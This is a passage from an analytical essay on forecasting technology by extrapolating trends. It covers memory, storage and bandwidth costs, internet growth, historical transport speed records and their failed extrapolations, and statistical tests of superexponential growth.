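The main cause is demand from AI data centers. Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, adds that disrupted helium supplies could worsen the shortage. Manufacturers fill large disks with helium because it creates less drag on the spinning platters than air.

The slowdown in memory chips started earlier, and their recent price rise has been steeper. For twenty years, makers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years. According to a standard textbook that Rieber cites, capacity then doubled every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit chip rose from $8.70 to $48 between October 2025 and September 2026. That rise cancels about two and a half doublings of memory per dollar, or about ten years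 of progress at the 2006 to 2010 pace.

This matters for forecasts of computing power because memory has become a large part of the cost of computing. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The market research firm also expects DRAM prices to keep rising into 2027, though more slowly. Its quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further increase of 8% to 31% over that year.

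Chips are as dense as they were before the shortage, and prices may fall when new factories open. Kurzweil argues that money flowing into computing speeds up its improvement. That may be right over ten years, but over one or two years the extra money has mostly raised prices.

### Three ways to measure bandwidth

Bandwidth is the number of bits a connection can carry per second. Forecasters have measured its growth by the total capacity of networks, the speed of one user's connection, and the cost of moving data. These three measures give very different growth rates.

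The boldest forecast was the technology writer George Gilder's 1995 prediction that total deployed bandwidth would triple every year, doubling every seven and a half months. Gray remarked in 1999 that this had so far been too pessimistic, but growth later fell short of it. According to notes Naik compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated that worldwide telecommunication grew about 60% a year from 2000 to 2007. That is 27-fold in seven years, where tripling would have given about 2,200-fold. The comparison is a little unfair to Gilder, because Hilbert and López estimated what people sent, while he was predicting capacity, including fiber that nobody was using yet.

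Claims about traffic were just as inflated. Lightwave's *Internet still growing dramatically, says Caspian Networks' CTO* (2001) reports that Lawrence Roberts measured fourfold annual growth through early 2001. Roberts had been the principal architect of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. He was now chief technology officer of Caspian, which made internet routers, and he concluded that carriers would soon have to start building again. Other measurements showed traffic roughly doubling each year, apart from a burst in 1995 and 1996. Fourfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 1,024 over five years, compared with 32 for annual doubling.

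Nielsen's law predicts slower growth and has been more accurate. In 1998 the web usability expert Jakob Nielsen proposed that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year, doubling every 21 months. He based this on his own connections, starting with a 300-bit-per-second modem in 1984. Growth at that rate from 1984 gives about 290 megabits per second in 2018 and 7.5 gigabits per second in 2026. Providers in some cities sell home connections that fast, although most households have far slower ones. The law roughly tracks the fastest connections available at any time, so it can hold even as the typical user falls further behind.

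Roberts's series is the longest for cost. The cost of moving a terabit halved every 79 months from before 1960 until about 1993, and every 12 months afterwards. A forecaster in 1993 who extrapolated from three decades of steady data would have predicted roughly a threefold drop over the next ten years, but halving every 12 months gives a thousandfold drop in that time.

Roberts credits fiber, deregulation and dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colors of light through one fiber. Each color carries its own stream of data, so a carrier can multiply the capacity of a cable already in the ground. The Technium presents the break as evidence that regulation can change the slope of a trend, and dates the American Telecommunications Act to 1993. Congress passed that act in 1996, so it cannot have started a decline that began in 1993, though it may have helped sustain it. Roberts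 was also tracking market prices, so some of the drop may reflect a one-time cut in the old telephone monopolies' profit margins due to competition.

Networks also need switches, which read the address on each packet of data and pass it on. Roberts (2000), in *Beyond Moore's law*, compared the first ARPANET switches of 1969 with the most modern ones of 1999 and found that performance per dollar had doubled every 21 months. Computers had improved at the same rate since 1958. In 1969 he had predicted a doubling every 18.6 months for computers, and he calls the revision "a remarkably small correction". Over 41 years, however, the difference between the two rates amounts to three doublings, or a factor of eight.

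### Counting hosts

A host, or node, is a computer connected to the internet. Kurzweil (2006) recalls that while writing his first book in 1985, he saw the ARPANET double each year, from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000. Hardly anyone outside research had heard of it. He assumed that the doubling would continue for ten more years, which gave tens of millions of nodes in the mid-1990s, and predicted that the network would then be impossible to overlook.

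The forecast was good. If the 10,000 nodes were counted in 1985, annual doubling gives about 160 million in 1999. Gray put the actual number that year at 100 million, so the forecast was off by less than one doubling out of fourteen. Kurzweil gave his account two decades later and used round numbers, but the internet's growth in the 1990s was large and clear.

It succeeded because the network still had far fewer hosts than potential users. Forty million hosts was less than one for every hundred people alive at the time, so a limit set by population would not yet have slowed growth noticeably. Gray described the internet as "merely doubling in size each year" and thought it would probably become much larger. But if the number of hosts had kept doubling annually from his 100 million, there would now be more than a million for every person on Earth.

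Growth slowed much earlier than that. Labnol's *The Size of Internet to Double Every 5 Years* describes a study that used data from December 2001 to December 2006 and found that the internet doubled in size only every 5.32 years. "Size" can refer to machines, networks or websites, so this figure may not be directly comparable with Kurzweil's. The Internet Systems Consortium's host survey, the longest-lived of its kind, counted about a billion hosts in the mid-2010s, and the count then barely changed until the survey ended in 2019. Part of the leveling is an artifact, because phones and home computers often share a public address and a survey of addresses can miss them. Counting users avoids this problem. Roughly 70% or more of the world's people are now online, so at the current population the number of users can grow by only about half a doubling.

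The number of devices can still grow, since a person can own several and machines can exchange data without human involvement. But a forecaster who switches from counting people to counting devices needs a new estimate of the limit. This also affects Kurzweil's equations for technological growth, which include a term for the value of networks.

A limit to growth can be hard to locate even when it is known to exist. Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, assumed that people produce and consume most digital data, so yearly output must level off as population does. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to seven yearly totals for 2006 to 2012, the later ones being forecasts. The correlation with the data was 0.9997 for the exponential curve and 0.9999 for the logistic. By 2342 the exponential gives more bits than there are elementary particles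 in the universe, so Makarenko rightly rejected it as a long-range forecast. He trusted the logistic curve's ceiling of 13.2 zettabytes a year (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) and predicted that output would reach 90% of it by 2020. Seven points from the steep part of the curve were too few to locate the ceiling, and industry estimates for 2020 are several times higher than his figure.

### The world's total capacity

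In 2011, Hilbert and López published totals for analog and digital technology from 1986 to 2007. They expressed stored information as if it were compressed as tightly as possible, so that a videotape could be compared with a disk. Naik reports the growth rates below, and the last column compounds them over 21 years.

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth from 1986 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
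| Special-purpose computing | 83% | 14 months | about 300,000-fold |
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months | about 15,000-fold |
| Telecommunication | 28% | 34 months | about 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months | about 80-fold |

Special-purpose computing, done by chips that handle one kind of job inside a phone, a camera or a graphics card, rose from 60% of all computing in 1986 to 97% in 2007. That year, general-purpose machines could carry out 6.4 billion billion instructions per second, and the world stored about 290 billion gigabytes.

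All four grew exponentially on average, but computing grew much faster than everything it depends on. The world's general-purpose computing capacity per bit of storage was nearly 200 times as high in 2007 as in 1986. Forecasters therefore can't assume that machines will match the speed and the memory of a brain at the same time.

Telecommunication growth also sped up within the period, which the averages don't show. It was 6% a year from 1986 to 1993, 23% from 1993 to 2000 and 60% from 2000 to 2007. The shift from telephone calls to internet data explains this more simply than the kind of acceleration Kurzweil finds in computing, though the two look alike on a logarithmic chart. In 1986 nearly all telecommunication was telephone calls, which grow slowly. Internet data were a small share but grew very fast, and by 2007 they made up 97% of the total. When a fast exponential overtakes a slow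 one, the growth rate of their sum rises for a while and then settles at the faster rate, even if neither part accelerates.

Total storage grew only 23% a year, even though disks improved much faster, because the total for the early years included a large stock of analog media such as videotape.

Totals like these measure something different from Moore's or Kryder's law. The amount of computing or storage that people buy in a year equals what a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars they spend, so it can grow because products improve or because buyers spend more. For example, TechRadar reports that in the third quarter of 2026, DRAM makers took in 369% more revenue than a year earlier but shipped only about 4% more bits, so each dollar bought 78% less memory.

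The distinction also provides a check on the computing figures. Nordhaus found that computing per dollar doubled about every year after 1985, while Hilbert and López found that the world's general-purpose computing capacity doubled every 18 months. Together, these rates imply that the world's spending on computers halved every three years, which did not happen. The two studies measured performance in different ways, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply or divide one series by the other.

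Growth in total storage shipments has slowed, as has the decline in price. Manufacturers shipped about 19 times as much disk capacity in 1999 as in 1995. According to Lauhoff (2026), combined yearly shipments of flash, disk and tape took 17 years, from 2008 to 2025, to grow 18-fold.

Internet host counts and Gilder's bandwidth are totals, so population and budgets limit them. Kryder's law and Roberts's cost series describe what a dollar buys, which depends more on physics and engineering. A halt in the growth of internet users is therefore not evidence that chips or disks have stopped improving, nor was the 1990s boom in hosts evidence that chips would continue to improve.

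### Are the trends independent evidence?

If storage, bandwidth and computing improved for separate reasons, three exponential trends would be much stronger evidence than one, and progress in two could continue if the third stopped. If they share a cause, a forecaster who cites all three is partly counting the same evidence three times. Kelly asked Kryder and Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies internet growth, about this.

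Kryder denied any direct relationship between Moore's law and his own. Chips and magnetic disks depend on different physics and manufacturing processes, so he thought progress in chips could stop while disks continued to improve. Odlyzko called the trends "highly correlated and synergistic", because they draw on the same pool of basic science and technology. He found it hard, though not impossible, to imagine that optical or wireless communication could progress for long if transistor density stopped improving.

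The record since then partly supports each of them. Improvements in disks, DRAM and processor clock speeds slowed at different times and for different technical reasons, as Kryder's view would suggest, although he was wrong about whether disks or flash would slow first. But in 2026 the prices of disks, flash and DRAM all jumped within months of each other because they share customers, and AI companies wanted all three at once.

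These trends also all benefit from miniaturization. Kurzweil estimates that technology shrinks by a factor of about five in each dimension per decade. Anything that depends on how many parts fit in an area then improves 25-fold per decade, doubling every 2.2 years, which is close to both Moore's 1975 rate and Kryder's law. The Technium notes that all its examples of lasting exponential progress involve working at small scales, and that steel has not become exponentially harder. Kelly was looking for exponential trends when he collected these examples, so their number can't show how common such trends are.

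Kryder offered another explanation for the similar doubling times across industries. A company takes one to two years to design, test, manufacture and market an improvement, and engineers can usually deliver a factor of two but rarely five or ten. If he is right, the similarity reflects how companies organize their work as much as the technologies themselves.

Some pairs of trends are more independent than others. DNA sequencing is fairly independent of Moore's law. The biophysicist Rob Carlson attributes most of its falling cost to new methods, cheaper reagents and running many reactions at once, and told Kelly that an end to Moore's law would make little difference. Disk density is also reasonably independent. Roberts's network switches are a poor example of independence because a switch is a specialized computer, so its 21-month doubling time adds almost no evidence beyond the same figure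 for computers. This overlap limits what pooled statistics can prove, including those in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which draws on the series that Koh and Magee assembled.

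## Records of transport speed and the forecasts drawn from them

Forecasters were extending charts of travel speed more than a decade before Moore drew his line through five data points. The dates they forecast have all passed, so travel speed allows a complete test of the method, which is not yet possible for computing.

### The Air Force chart of 1953

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles in history and extended the curve. The extended curve reached orbital speed, about 17,500 miles per hour, in late 1957, and escape speed, which is enough to leave Earth for good, soon afterwards. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and one of its probes reached escape speed in January 1959.

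This success is known from later retellings. The rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine gave an early one in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from his 1961 article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". Stine was well placed to know, since he worked closely with a former chief of the office, but he was writing more than three years after Sputnik. The Technium quotes the popular version, in which the curve pointed to orbital speed within four years, from *The Spike*, a book on the singularity by the Australian writer Damien Broderick. The chart beside the quotation is labelled "Martino72-43", which suggests that it comes from a 1972 work by the Air Force forecaster Joseph Martino and not from 1953.

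The accounts also disagree about the chart's purpose. The Technium describes a planning tool for deciding which aircraft to fund. Stine says the officers wanted to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act. If he is right, the officers may have tried several curves and shown the most exciting one.

Aircraft records alone could not have produced the 1957 date. By The Technium's figures, the record rose from 37 miles per hour in 1905 to 755 in 1953, doubling every 11 years. Orbital speed was another four and a half doublings away, which at that pace would have taken until about 2003. The officers must have assumed that growth would speed up sharply, or included rockets. Germany's V-2 missile reached about 3,500 miles per hour in the 1940s, so The Technium's statement that none of the necessary technology existed in 1953 is too strong.

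Sputnik was launched on a rocket designed as a weapon, the Soviet R-7 intercontinental missile. Such missiles need nearly orbital speed, and according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020), the R-7's designers originally planned for 13,000 knots, or 15,000 miles per hour. The same study tracks the fastest way to carry a weapon across the Atlantic from 1493 onward. It estimates that the R-7 arrived about 500 years ahead of the past trend, although another chart of speed puts Sputnik's launcher on schedule.

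The curve was more accurate than most experts. An editor's note to Stine's article lists their forecasts. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. Stine himself guessed that a person would reach orbit in 1967, but it happened in 1961. By January 1960, however, *Look* magazine's pool of experts correctly expected people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Asking engineers worked very well once there were rockets and budgets to examine, while Stine's 1961 extrapolations failed badly.

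### One curve from many vehicles

Stine's curve starts with a person running at 10 miles per hour in 30,000 BC and continues through horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets. Stine noticed that each kind of vehicle improves quickly and then levels off at its practical limit. An envelope curve of speed records omits this leveling because it includes only the fastest vehicle at any given time, so the flat line for horses disappears once trains are faster.

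The table gives doubling times for four stretches of his curve, using 1938 for "the late 1930s" and 1,320 miles per hour for Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound).

| Stretch of the curve | Miles per hour | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to express train | 30 to 128 | 2000 BC to 1905 | 1,900 years |
| Express train to propeller aircraft | 128 to 500 | 1905 to 1938 | 17 years |
| Propeller aircraft to rocket plane | 500 to 1,320 | 1938 to 1952 | 10 years |
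| Rocket plane to crewed orbit | 1,320 to 17,500 | 1952 to 1961 | 2.4 years |

Stine's curve bends upward on a logarithmic chart because the intervals between its S-curves shrank, from nearly four thousand years between horse and train to a few decades between aircraft and rocket, and because the rocket's maximum speed was so much higher than the aircraft's. Evenly spaced S-curves would have given a straight line, as Kurzweil expects for computing. The acceleration therefore depends on three changes of vehicle, and no reason is given to expect a fourth.

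Some of the points are also imprecise. Stine has ships reaching about 40 miles per hour by 1800, but in AI Impacts' data the record Atlantic steamship of 1884 averaged 21 miles per hour. The jumps between vehicles are so large that such errors hardly change how the curve looks, so readers can easily trust the smooth line too much.

### Infinite speed by 1982

Stine's curve still bent upward on a logarithmic chart, even after he compressed the time axis as well. He concluded that vehicles carrying people would reach "near-infinite speeds" by 1982, and worried that this might be too cautious. He gave no formula for the date. A simple hyperbola through his last two points becomes infinite within about a year of the first crewed orbit, two decades before 1982, so the date depended heavily on how he drew the curve.

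He knew of no engine that could do this, but he inferred that a major scientific breakthrough had to be close, because otherwise the curve would stop rising. This reverses the usual argument, in which a forecaster extends a trend because there is some reason to think the technology can keep improving.

Stine extended other curves in the same way. By 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun gives off, which is about 20 trillion times what the whole world uses today. Anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. By 1970 a computer, or several linked together, might have as many circuits as the human brain, a number he put at four billion. (He included population too.)

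Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, a message to a mailing list for futurists, called the figure of four billion pure guesswork but credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing. This assessment is fair, since doubling every two years from Intel's first processor gives four billion transistors in about 2013, and the largest chips did pass that number in the early 2010s. The forecast was about forty years too early because it overestimated the rate of growth. The forecast for transport speed would have been wrong even with twice as much time.

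Stine warned his readers to consider all the trends together rather than extend one curve while everything else stood still. This did little to protect his own forecasts, because the same mistake produced both his speed and energy forecasts, so they supported each other. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, calculates that accelerating a 100-ton starship to 99.99% of the speed of light would take more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, still roughly a thousand years of the world's present energy use. But the Sun gives off that much in under two thousandths of a second, so on Stine's energy curve a single traveler would have had enough energy for the trip.

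Broderick calls the curves "totally bogus" because they join several unrelated histories. He still expects a singularity in the middle of this century, because he thinks other trends will not stop in time to prevent it. In his 1986 sequel, Stine dropped the most extreme forecasts and predicted only that people would be numerous and rich in a hundred years.

### What the records did next

Air and land speed records both accelerated for a few years, but neither acceleration lasted. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the official record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it, and by 129 miles per hour a year from then until 1965. It then rose more slowly than before 1956, from 2,070 miles per hour in 1965 to 2,193 in 1976, where the series ends. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, jet-powered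 cars raised the record's rate of increase from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around 1964.

The fastest people in history are still the crew of Apollo 10, who reached 24,791 miles per hour on 26 May 1969. Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, reached about 24,664 miles per hour on its return, according to collectSPACE's *Artemis II crew flew fast, earned patch* (2026). IFLScience reports that it was likely to break the record until NASA chose a gentler entry into the atmosphere to protect the heat shield.

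Some coverage suggested that Artemis II had broken the record easily. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* quotes the pilot, Victor Glover, as saying the onboard screens showed Mach 38.89, or 29,839 miles per hour. The figure in miles per hour is the Mach number multiplied by the speed of sound at sea level. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air where the capsule was fastest, so the same Mach number there means a lower speed. This is why NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026) could give 35 times the speed of sound at the top of the atmosphere, and other reports 32, without any real disagreement about the capsule's speed.

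Despite fifty-seven years of engineering between them, the two capsules reached nearly the same speed because gravity, not their engines, produced it. Both fell to Earth from the distance of the Moon, and such a fall always ends at just under escape speed. Only a crew returning from somewhere farther away, such as Mars, would be likely to arrive much faster.

The record for human distance from Earth has stalled along with the speed record. Sullivan (1997), in *Re*, a later message to the same list, quotes the programmer Hal Finney's remark that anyone extending the records from about 1970 would have predicted that people would reach Jupiter by 2000. Jupiter is never closer to Earth than about 365 million miles. Artemis II set a new distance record of 252,756 miles, less than 2% beyond the one Apollo 13 set in 1970.

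Uncrewed probes have flown faster. The German-American probe Helios 2 set a record of 153,454 miles per hour in April 1976, which NASA's Parker Solar Probe broke in 2018, according to NASA's *Parker Solar Probe Becomes Fastest-Ever Spacecraft*. Parker reached 430,000 miles per hour on 24 December 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Parker Solar Probe Makes History With Closest Pass to the Sun* (2024), and matched that speed again in June 2026, according to Jalopnik's *This Is The Fastest Object Ever Built By Man*. The record thus rose by a factor of 2.8 in 48 years, or a doubling every 33 years. Parker also gets its speed by falling, in this case toward the Sun, and an object that fell all the way to the Sun's surface would arrive at only about 1.4 million miles per hour, or 0.2% of the speed of light.

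George Whitesides, then chief executive of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, drew a later version of Stine's chart for a conference on interstellar travel. The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* reproduces the chart, which shows top speed rising for two centuries and then levelling off. Whitesides noted that if tenfold gains resumed, vehicles could reach the speed of light by 2060. Light is about 27,000 times as fast as Apollo 10 was, so reaching that speed by 2060 from a start in 2026 would take a tenfold gain about every eight years. Crewed vehicles matched that pace between 1952 and 1961, but the switch from rocket planes to orbital capsules gave only one tenfold gain, and reaching light speed would take more than four in a row. Kelly bet against it, and physics rules it out because nothing with mass can reach the speed of light.

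### Energy, money and demand

A vehicle's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. In air of a given density, drag also rises with roughly the square of speed, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Aircraft can partly avoid this increase by flying higher, where the air is thinner. The supersonic airliner Concorde cruised at 55,000 to 60,000 feet, but according to Nautilus, it still needed a narrow cabin and engines with twice the thrust of those on other large jets.

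Rockets can escape air resistance by leaving the atmosphere, but they have to carry their fuel, plus more fuel to lift that fuel. The best chemical engines expel gas at about 10,000 miles per hour. To gain a speed of v miles per hour, a rocket must weigh e^(v/10,000) times as much at the start as at the end, even ignoring gravity and air resistance. This ratio is about 12 for 25,000 miles per hour, 150 for 50,000 and 22,000 for 100,000. Each doubling of speed squares the ratio, so exponential growth in speed would require double exponential growth in the size of rockets. Other kinds of engine could relax this limit. Electric thrusters already do so for small probes that can accelerate for months, but their thrust is far too weak to lift anything off the ground.

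Cost and politics limited the speed of airliners well before any physical limit did. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, before Concorde had carried a paying passenger. According to Aero Corner, the ban removed every profitable overland route. Braniff flew leased Concordes between Washington and Dallas for 17 months, but at subsonic speeds. After a crash killed 113 people in 2000, Concorde returned briefly to service and was retired in 2003. AOPA's *Last flight of the Concorde* attributes the retirement to the crash and to weak demand after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

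In *Why hasn't airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, Boom Supersonic suspects that the US ban on supersonic flight over land was meant to protect American manufacturers. Boom wants to sell a new supersonic airliner, so it has a reason to blame regulation. But it also says that airlines could never have filled the Boeing 2707, a planned American rival to Concorde with 300 seats and a speed of Mach 3, at the fares required. Boeing gave up the project when Congress withdrew the subsidy.

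Airlines are now under pressure to fly slower. Robson (2025), in *Why your flight could take longer in the future*, describes a University of Cambridge study that found flying about 15% slower would cut fuel use by 5 to 7% and add about 50 minutes to a transatlantic flight.

Passengers also save less time with each increase in speed. According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, steamships cut the Atlantic crossing from more than ten days in the late 1830s to about six by the 1870s, saving at least four days. A jet takes six or seven hours, so doubling its speed would save about three hours and would not shorten the trip to the airport.

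### Platt's plateaus

While speed records were still rising, John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, compared several steep trends and argued that most were past the middle of an S-curve. Platt (1965) wrote in *The Step to Man* that the question of how long speed could continue to accelerate was easy "because it is finished". People leave the ground for the air above about 100 miles per hour and leave the air for orbit above about 17,000, and both steps had already happened. He added that once anyone could reach almost any point on the globe within a day, cutting the trip to six hours or one hour would never again make as much difference.

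He was right about speed, and he made his forecast four years before the crewed record was last broken. He was also right about bombs, whose power had grown a millionfold within about a decade. He wrote that countries could build larger ones but didn't need them, even for the most overwhelming military purposes. Nobody has since tested a bomb larger than the Soviet one of 1961.

Platt's example from physics is harder to judge because the result depends on how energy is measured. The energy of the largest particle accelerators had risen tenfold every seven years, from half a million electron volts in the late 1920s to 30 billion. Platt doubted that another hundred-thousandfold gain would follow in 35 years, because the machines were becoming too expensive. By 2000 the most powerful accelerator gave each particle only about 30 times as much energy as in 1965, far below the trend. But physicists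 had learned to collide two beams, which wastes far less energy than hitting a stationary target. Producing equally violent collisions with one beam and a stationary target would have taken about 60,000 times the beam energy of 1965, which is close to the gain Platt had doubted.

Platt's clear mistake was about computers. He estimated that they had improved by a factor of 100,000 in twenty years and reported that designers expected only another factor of 10 to 100. By Nordhaus's rates, computing per dollar improved about 300-fold over the next twenty years, and the total gain passed 100,000-fold in the early 1990s. Platt thought the limit was close because signals inside a machine cannot travel faster than light. He overlooked that signals have less distance to cover in a smaller machine, although Moore had published his forecast of ever denser chips four months earlier.

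### The scaling-down argument

Kelly argues that computing continued to improve while transport stalled because the two depend differently on energy. Energy matters little in technologies that work by getting smaller, he says, but in those that work by getting bigger or faster, the energy required grows as quickly as the performance. Engineers knew something similar before Moore's law had a name. Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, had tested model aircraft in wind tunnels and seen how much changes with size. In 1960 he told a conference audience that included Moore that circuits might also benefit from shrinking. Moore's friend Carver Mead later calculated that a chip's efficiency would rise with the cube of the reduction in scale.

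Passenger vehicles cannot improve by shrinking, as chips do, because their passengers stay the same size. Moore joked that if air travel had progressed like chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but would be the size of a shoebox. Shrinking could help uncrewed probes, since bringing a gram to a given speed takes a hundred-millionth of the energy needed for 100 tons.

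The Space Review raised the same objection to a Moore's law for space travel, which two enthusiasts had proposed based on the chip industry's record. The exponential trends that do exist in space technology are slow. *Moore's Law and Space Exploration* finds that the working life of satellites doubles about every 15 years, roughly as often as top transport speed doubled on average from the first railways to Apollo.

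The argument is a convincing explanation of why speed is a poor guide to computing, but it is less useful for predicting which technologies will improve exponentially. The Technium quotes Carl Anderson of IBM as saying that aircraft performance grew exponentially until it reached the speed of sound. That is roughly true of airliners, but the official speed record rose fastest just after aircraft had passed the speed of sound. Kelly also put solar panels and batteries among the energy technologies that do not improve exponentially, but over the following decade the prices of both fell by about 90%, halving about every three years. Prices fell because of cheaper manufacturing and larger factories, with only modest gains in the energy that a panel or a battery delivers.

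Shrinking transistors freed computing from energy limits only temporarily. Heat stopped the rise of processor clock speed, the closest counterpart in computing to vehicle speed, around 2004. Computing power continued to grow because several cores could share a job. Travel has no equivalent, since two airliners can carry twice as many people across the Atlantic as one but cannot get any of them there sooner.

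## Statistical tests of the trends taken together

Charts of vehicle speed bent upward for decades before progress stalled. A chart alone cannot show whether such a bend is larger than chance would produce, or which of several upward-bending curves it follows. The main statistical test for information technology is in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, which Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and John Paul Gonzales published in 2011. The test rejects a single exponential for storage, bandwidth and computing, but cannot establish which faster curve should replace it. Later backtests measure how quickly errors grow when forecasters extend an exponential anyway.

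### Six series of records

The test uses data that Koh and Magee collected in 2006. They sorted information technology by whether it stores, moves or transforms information, and measured each function with and without its cost, in 2004 dollars.

| Function | Performance | Performance for the money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | megabits per cubic centimeter | megabits per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
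| Bandwidth | kilobits per second | kilobits per second per kilometer per dollar | single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computation | million instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | mechanical calculators to supercomputers |

Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The six series amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, because a machine that sets a record for speed often sets one for speed per dollar too. The computing series are also not independent of those that other forecasters use. AI Impacts notes that Koh and Magee took most of their computing data from Moravec, as Nordhaus did.

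Each series is a record envelope, which includes a data point only if no earlier one beats it. Researchers can therefore work from patchy historical sources, since they need only the best machine of each period. The drawback is that a record series never falls, and it gains no new points when progress stops, whereas an ordinary series would gain flat ones. For example, a curve fitted today to the speed records of crewed vehicles would not show the stall since Apollo 10.

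### A curve with an adjustable bend

Koh and Magee fitted straight lines to the logarithms of their data. This method assumes that the trend is straight and that each point's deviation from it is independent of the others. Nagy's team checked the deviations and found both assumptions false. Technologies tend to stay above or below their trend for years at a time, so neighboring points carry overlapping information, and treating them as independent makes a test's result look too certain. The team therefore modeled the deviations as correlated, with the correlation weakening as the years between them increase.

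For the trend itself the team used a flexible power function:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

In this formula, y is performance, α sets its starting level, β sets the pace of growth, and λ sets how the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential, e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is above zero and faster when λ is below zero. In the faster case, performance becomes infinite in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β, when the bracket reaches zero. Setting λ = −1 gives the simple hyperbola.

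Even small negative values of λ have large effects. The formula makes the growth rate proportional to performance raised to the power −λ, so at λ = −0.05 every tenfold gain in performance raises the growth rate by 12%. The doubling time then falls linearly by 0.693 × 0.05 years each year, or about four months per decade, and the singularity is the year in which it reaches zero.

The best-fitting λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so the doubling times had shrunk, and a constant doubling time did not fit the data.

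Each fit also gives a singularity year, but the team judged the uncertainties "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". For example, if performance was doubling every two years in 2000, the formula puts the singularity in 2029 for a λ of −0.1, in 2058 for −0.05, and in 2289 for −0.01. All three values mean faster-than-exponential growth, so strong evidence that λ is negative can still leave the date almost completely undetermined.

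The uncertainty is also lopsided. Halving the size of λ doubles the wait, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so a symmetric standard error in years understates the chance of a very late date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a model in which each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. In this model the singularity is certain to come, but the average wait is infinite if the acceleration might be arbitrarily weak. Fits to much longer histories are no steadier, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that the fitted year can shift substantially with the choice of the last observation.

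### Four curves without a winner

The power function is only one way to grow faster than an exponential, so the team also fitted the double exponential that Kurzweil had proposed and a piecewise exponential, which appears on a logarithmic chart as two straight lines that meet at a break. Researchers can support almost any story by choosing where to put breaks, so the team estimated the date of the break as part of the fit.

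A curve with more adjustable parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler version of itself. To correct for this, the team used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each added parameter. With 30 data points, the penalty is 3.4 points per parameter. The exponential has four parameters (two of them describe the noise), the power function and the double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six.

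Even after the penalty, the piecewise exponential beat the power function in five of the six series, all but raw bandwidth. The double exponential did worse than the power function in four. The team considered these differences much too small to rank the functions and ruled out only the plain exponential. The piecewise exponential beat the plain one significantly in every series, although the ordinary test probably overstates this result because it does not fully account for the search for the best break date.

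In the piecewise exponential, growth runs at one constant rate before the break and at another after it, as in Nordhaus's account of computing before and after the Second World War. This curve has no continuing acceleration, whereas the other two faster curves imply that doubling times will keep shrinking. Rejecting a single exponential therefore shows that progress was faster late in the period than early on, but not that it was still speeding up at the end.

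The team objects that the piecewise curve will probably forecast badly, since if there have been two trends, there could be a third. That's true, but the cause may be how technology develops rather than the choice of curve. If trends do break without warning, a smooth curve hides the possibility of another break without removing it.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, defend the hyperbola on different grounds. Kurzweil had dismissed it because finite resources cannot produce infinite knowledge. They reply that the singularity date is only a deadline by which the trend must change its behavior. This reading is sensible, but the deadline exists only if the trend really is hyperbolic, and a piecewise exponential, which sets no deadline, fits about equally well. Singular growth could also follow other curves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence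 Explosions* describes some that lag behind every hyperbola until the last moment and still reach infinity.

The 2011 team also proposed a mechanism that produces the power function. In their model, an innovation is finished when the last of its many requirements is met, and its cost falls as its arrival becomes less surprising. Growth is faster than exponential if everything must be finished by a fixed date, which is the singularity. The mathematics works, but the team assumes this deadline and gives no reason why technology should have one.

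None of the four curves levels off, and Magee has a good argument against using one that does. In *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, a 2008 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he reported that a logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data puts the ceiling below 10,000 components per chip. The actual number by then was about a billion. Magee had looked at more than 40 long series, improving by anything from 1% to 45% a year, and concluded that they were "noisy" exponentials. One of the two people who assembled the data therefore prefers the exponential, which the test rejects. He explains that engineers build on accumulated capability, which makes progress proportional to what already exists.

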